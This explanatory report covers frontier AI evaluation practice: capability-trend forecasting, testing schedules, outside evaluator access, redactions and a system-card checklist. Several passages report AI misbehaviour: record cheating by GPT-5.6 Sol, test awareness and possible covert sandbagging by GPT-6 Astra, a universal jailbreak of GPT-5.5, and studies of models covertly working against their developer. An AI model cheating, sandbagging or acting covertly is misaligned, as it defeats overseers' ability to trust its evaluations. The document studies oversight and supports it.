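The 30-day margin in the example covers an error of only 19%. A developer who wants to allow for an error of a factor of two needs a margin of a full doubling time, which reduces the time left from 108 days to 16. A similar margin also helps protect against sudden jumps between models. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

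Evaluators can avoid some of this error by defining the threshold as a score on the same suite they use to measure the model. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, the mistake affects the threshold and the model's score equally and cancels out, unless experts chose the 40-hour threshold by thinking about real work.

### How the trend for hacking broke twice

A good estimate of the speed of progress can fail within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. For a model 1.74 doublings below a threshold, this change shortens the predicted time until the threshold is crossed from 13.9 months to 8.2.

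AISI had checked whether the newer figure depended on any one model by leaving out models one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggested that no single model was driving the trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both estimates. The check had shown that the trend fit past models well, but it could not show whether it would continue.

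AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Both models almost always solved its longest tasks, which went up to 12 hours. AISI also found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the first, so estimates of frontier capability can change without a new model release.

In a separate study, Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The recent rate is slower than AISI's, but both groups found that progress had sped up.

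Lyptus also put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks at about three hours, a quarter of METR's estimate for software tasks. The two studies used different tasks and computing limits, but a fourfold gap would add two doublings to the rule. Evaluators should therefore use the level and rate of progress for the ability they are worried about, and recalculate both after every assessment. When a model beats the trend, planning for the faster pace is safest until results from later models show otherwise.

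### Whether benchmarks exaggerate progress

Naam objects that all such calculations start from benchmarks, which he says greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He found a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google, where he puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, the rule could trigger safeguards 20 months too early.

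He also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's data support this at one level of reliability but much less at another. In March 2026, its agents completed only 23% of tasks of two to four hours and 13% of those of four to eight, compared with 46% and 35% in October. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
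|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is especially uncertain because it concerns tasks much shorter than those in the data. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. Still, the pattern suggests that agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks and only slightly better at completing short ones reliably.

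The relevant row depends on the threat. An attacker who can try repeatedly and check the result may need only a 50% success rate, or less. A company that wants AI to do research without supervision needs much higher reliability, so Naam's objection is stronger in that case.

The main reply to Naam is that assessing too late is worse than assessing too early. An unnecessary assessment wastes some computing and up to a couple of weeks of evaluators' time. If an assessment is late, people may already have used a dangerous model without safeguards, or someone may have stolen its weights, which nobody can undo. If a late discovery is 50 times as bad as an extra assessment, the extra assessment is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a late discovery.

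The Frontier Model Forum says early testing also helps developers plan safeguards and may reduce the total amount of evaluation, although testing during training has technical problems that need more research.

This reply justifies early tests more easily than early safeguards, because safeguards can burden users for months. A developer persuaded by Naam could raise the benchmark threshold and publish the evidence from real work for the change. Outsiders could then dispute that evidence, which they could not do if the developer tested less often instead.

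### What frequent testing costs

The Forum's durations, from days for an automated comparison to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment, matter more now that developers finish new models so quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Assessing all three for two weeks each would have taken six weeks of testing in about four months for each dangerous ability that needed a separate assessment.

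The leading model's score on Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, and every five points corresponds to a doubling of its time horizon. At that rate, the horizon grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. A full assessment every three months is therefore feasible and catches most gradual gains, but evaluators need smaller tests in between to catch sudden ones.

Better software can reduce the cost of testing. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Evaluators should still fix the stopping rule in advance.

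### A schedule in four tiers

A practical schedule is to run cheap tests constantly and use the results to decide when to run the expensive ones. The time limits below are suggestions for a developer's most capable models.

| Tier | When it is due | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators | At every saved checkpoint | Hours, automated |
| Comparison with older models | For every new model or major update, before more people get access | Days |
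| Full assessment of each dangerous ability | After half the time left under the rule, or after three months if that is sooner | A few days to two weeks |
| Large human study | About once a year, or when models gain a new kind of ability | Months |

A full assessment should also follow a jump in an indicator, a serious incident or the start of internal use. Under the rule, the model at 12 hours in the earlier example is due for its next full assessment after 54 days. The three-month limit falls before the rule's date only when a model is below about 8 hours, where the forecast is longer and less reliable.

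The first tier needs several indicators. OpenAI has proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, which is equivalent to pre-training loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but notes that perplexity doesn't capture anything a model learns after pre-training. OpenAI's figures showed little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed nearly all of that 90-fold increase.

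Human studies are too slow to clear individual models. With a four-month doubling time, horizons grow eightfold in a year, so a study's results always describe models well behind the frontier. Evaluators can still use the results to improve the automated tests they run on new models. Running the same tests on the studied models shows which scores correspond to real help for novices. If novices benefit at a lower score than expected, the developer should lower the threshold and recalculate the time left for every model it is still assessing.

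## Having the assessment checked by outsiders

A developer that assesses its own model chooses the tests, sees the results first and earns money if the model goes on sale. Outsiders can counter this conflict of interest. The usefulness of their check depends on how much they can see, how long they have, how independent they are of the developer, and what they may publish.

### What makes an outside check worth having

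Outsiders can check more with each level of access:

| Access | What outsiders can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | What ordinary users can get from it | What it could do without safeguards |
| A version with reduced safeguards, and its full chain of thought | Dangerous abilities, and cheating that shows in the reasoning | Whether a low score was deliberate |
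| Checkpoints, and permission to train them | Whether training on correct solutions raises a low score | How the model behaves in use inside the company |
| Internal records, systems and staff | Whether the developer follows its own rules | Whatever the company withholds or never recorded |

Time matters most when outsiders find nothing, because three days without success are weak evidence that a longer search would also fail.

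An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It accepts free access and tokens from developers, however, and needs their cooperation to test a closed model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator that relies on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if nobody pressures it.

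Readers can conclude less from a favourable report if the developer can block unfavourable ones. Suppose ten evaluators check a model, three find serious problems, and the developer blocks those three reports. The public then sees seven honest, reassuring reports and doesn't learn about the problems.

### Checks before a release

METR (2026) had good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but limited freedom to publish. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR did publish its finding of record levels of cheating, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes to the text.

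METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit METR's text. Ten days may be enough to notice a large jump in ability on those tasks, but that leaves little time to fix a faulty task or investigate an unexpected result.

Outsiders also need time to test again after the developer has fixed a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked on many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The safeguards may well have worked, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

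By May 2026, the American centre CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. These evaluations may have influenced companies and officials, but the centre is not allowed to publish them, so the public cannot use them to judge a developer's claims.

### Checking the developer's argument

An outside reviewer can also examine how a developer gets from its evidence to its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

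METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its usual tests had saturated. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were poorly worded and that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers easily. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (95% upper bound). METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that this was happening.

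For this review, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence, including an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster research. METR was still free to publish a critical verdict, which makes its favourable verdicts on other documents more credible.

A broader pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, so METR could assess the risk from agents that the public had never used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. Every outside report should include such a statement, because readers otherwise cannot tell how much a redaction matters.

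### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR staff may publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. As described, the arrangement combines strong access with strong freedom to publish.

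OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access", including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The newsletter thezvi gives the terms in more detail:

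| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a further study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
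| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

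thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and there are limits on whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Dismissed staff are not neutral witnesses, but the published terms support them on this point.

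The work is still useful with the narrower scope because METR will be able to sample checkpoints and read training transcripts from a frontier run, which it could not do by testing only a finished model. But if METR finds nothing wrong, that result will apply only to that run.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This work was separate from the embedded team and had different terms. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to thezvi, it withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

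METR started from the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's progress. The staff's figure and the lower one could both be right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, so progress is only about 1.8 times as fast.

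Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This range is wider than the statistical interval for the index (1.5 to 2.8) because it allows for doubts about the index itself. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which may exaggerate the gain.

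Early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. With a more normal earlier rate of 12.5 points a year, it would be about 1.5. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, so the estimate could be too low.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening, includes METR's admission that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more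 than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but not against letting a second independent body read the full report. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand it.

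With its access, METR found a greater acceleration than Anthropic's public documents had shown. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", KSL reported.

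The investigation led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, thought it already had. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a separate analysis in the following weeks.

The answer may depend on how Anthropic interprets "dramatic". Suppose it meant that AI had doubled the pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, just short of double. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above double, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

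### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an excellent outside check does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

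For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company may fix a flaw quietly or not mention who found it. A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem has gone, as GPT-5.5's safeguards showed. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on sectors such as medicines, transport and finance. Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, would cover part of this.

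### A checklist for reading a system card

Most readers see only the document a developer publishes. Under STREAM, a reporting standard first written for chemical and biological tests, developers should explain how each test relates to the threat, how they built and graded it, and how they elicited the model's performance. They should also report the results with uncertainty, give a human baseline and explain how the results affected their conclusion. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

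Readers can apply the questions below to any system card. A missing answer weakens the developer's claim that the model is safe, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

| Question | What went wrong in practice |
|---|---|
| Did the tests cover the final model and its final safeguards? | AISI could not verify the safeguards that OpenAI launched with GPT-5.5 |
| Which harness and compute limit did the evaluators use? | A higher token limit raised AISI's estimate of models' hacking horizon from about 2 hours to 14 |
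| Could the test still detect a dangerous level of ability? | Anthropic's tests of AI research saturated, and it fell back on a survey of 16 staff |
| Did anyone audit the tasks and the grader? | At least 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions |
| How did the evaluators score cheating? | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours under one rule and over 270 under another |
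| Did the model recognise the tests? | GPT-6 Astra showed such awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning level |
| Could a low score be deliberate? | OpenAI thought it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging by Astra reliably |
| Did anyone search for behaviour outside the planned tests? | One of Anthropic's security incidents sat in its records for about seven months |
| Has the wording of the threshold changed? | Anthropic reworded CB-2 in a way that looks harder to meet, and called it a clarification |
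| Do the results include the newest internal models? | Including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 |
| How long did outsiders have? | Apollo had three days with Astra and did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence |
| What could the developer remove from the outsiders' report? | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
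| What did the developer change because of the findings, and who checked the change? | 154 of 179 significant findings had no specific, publicly documented response |
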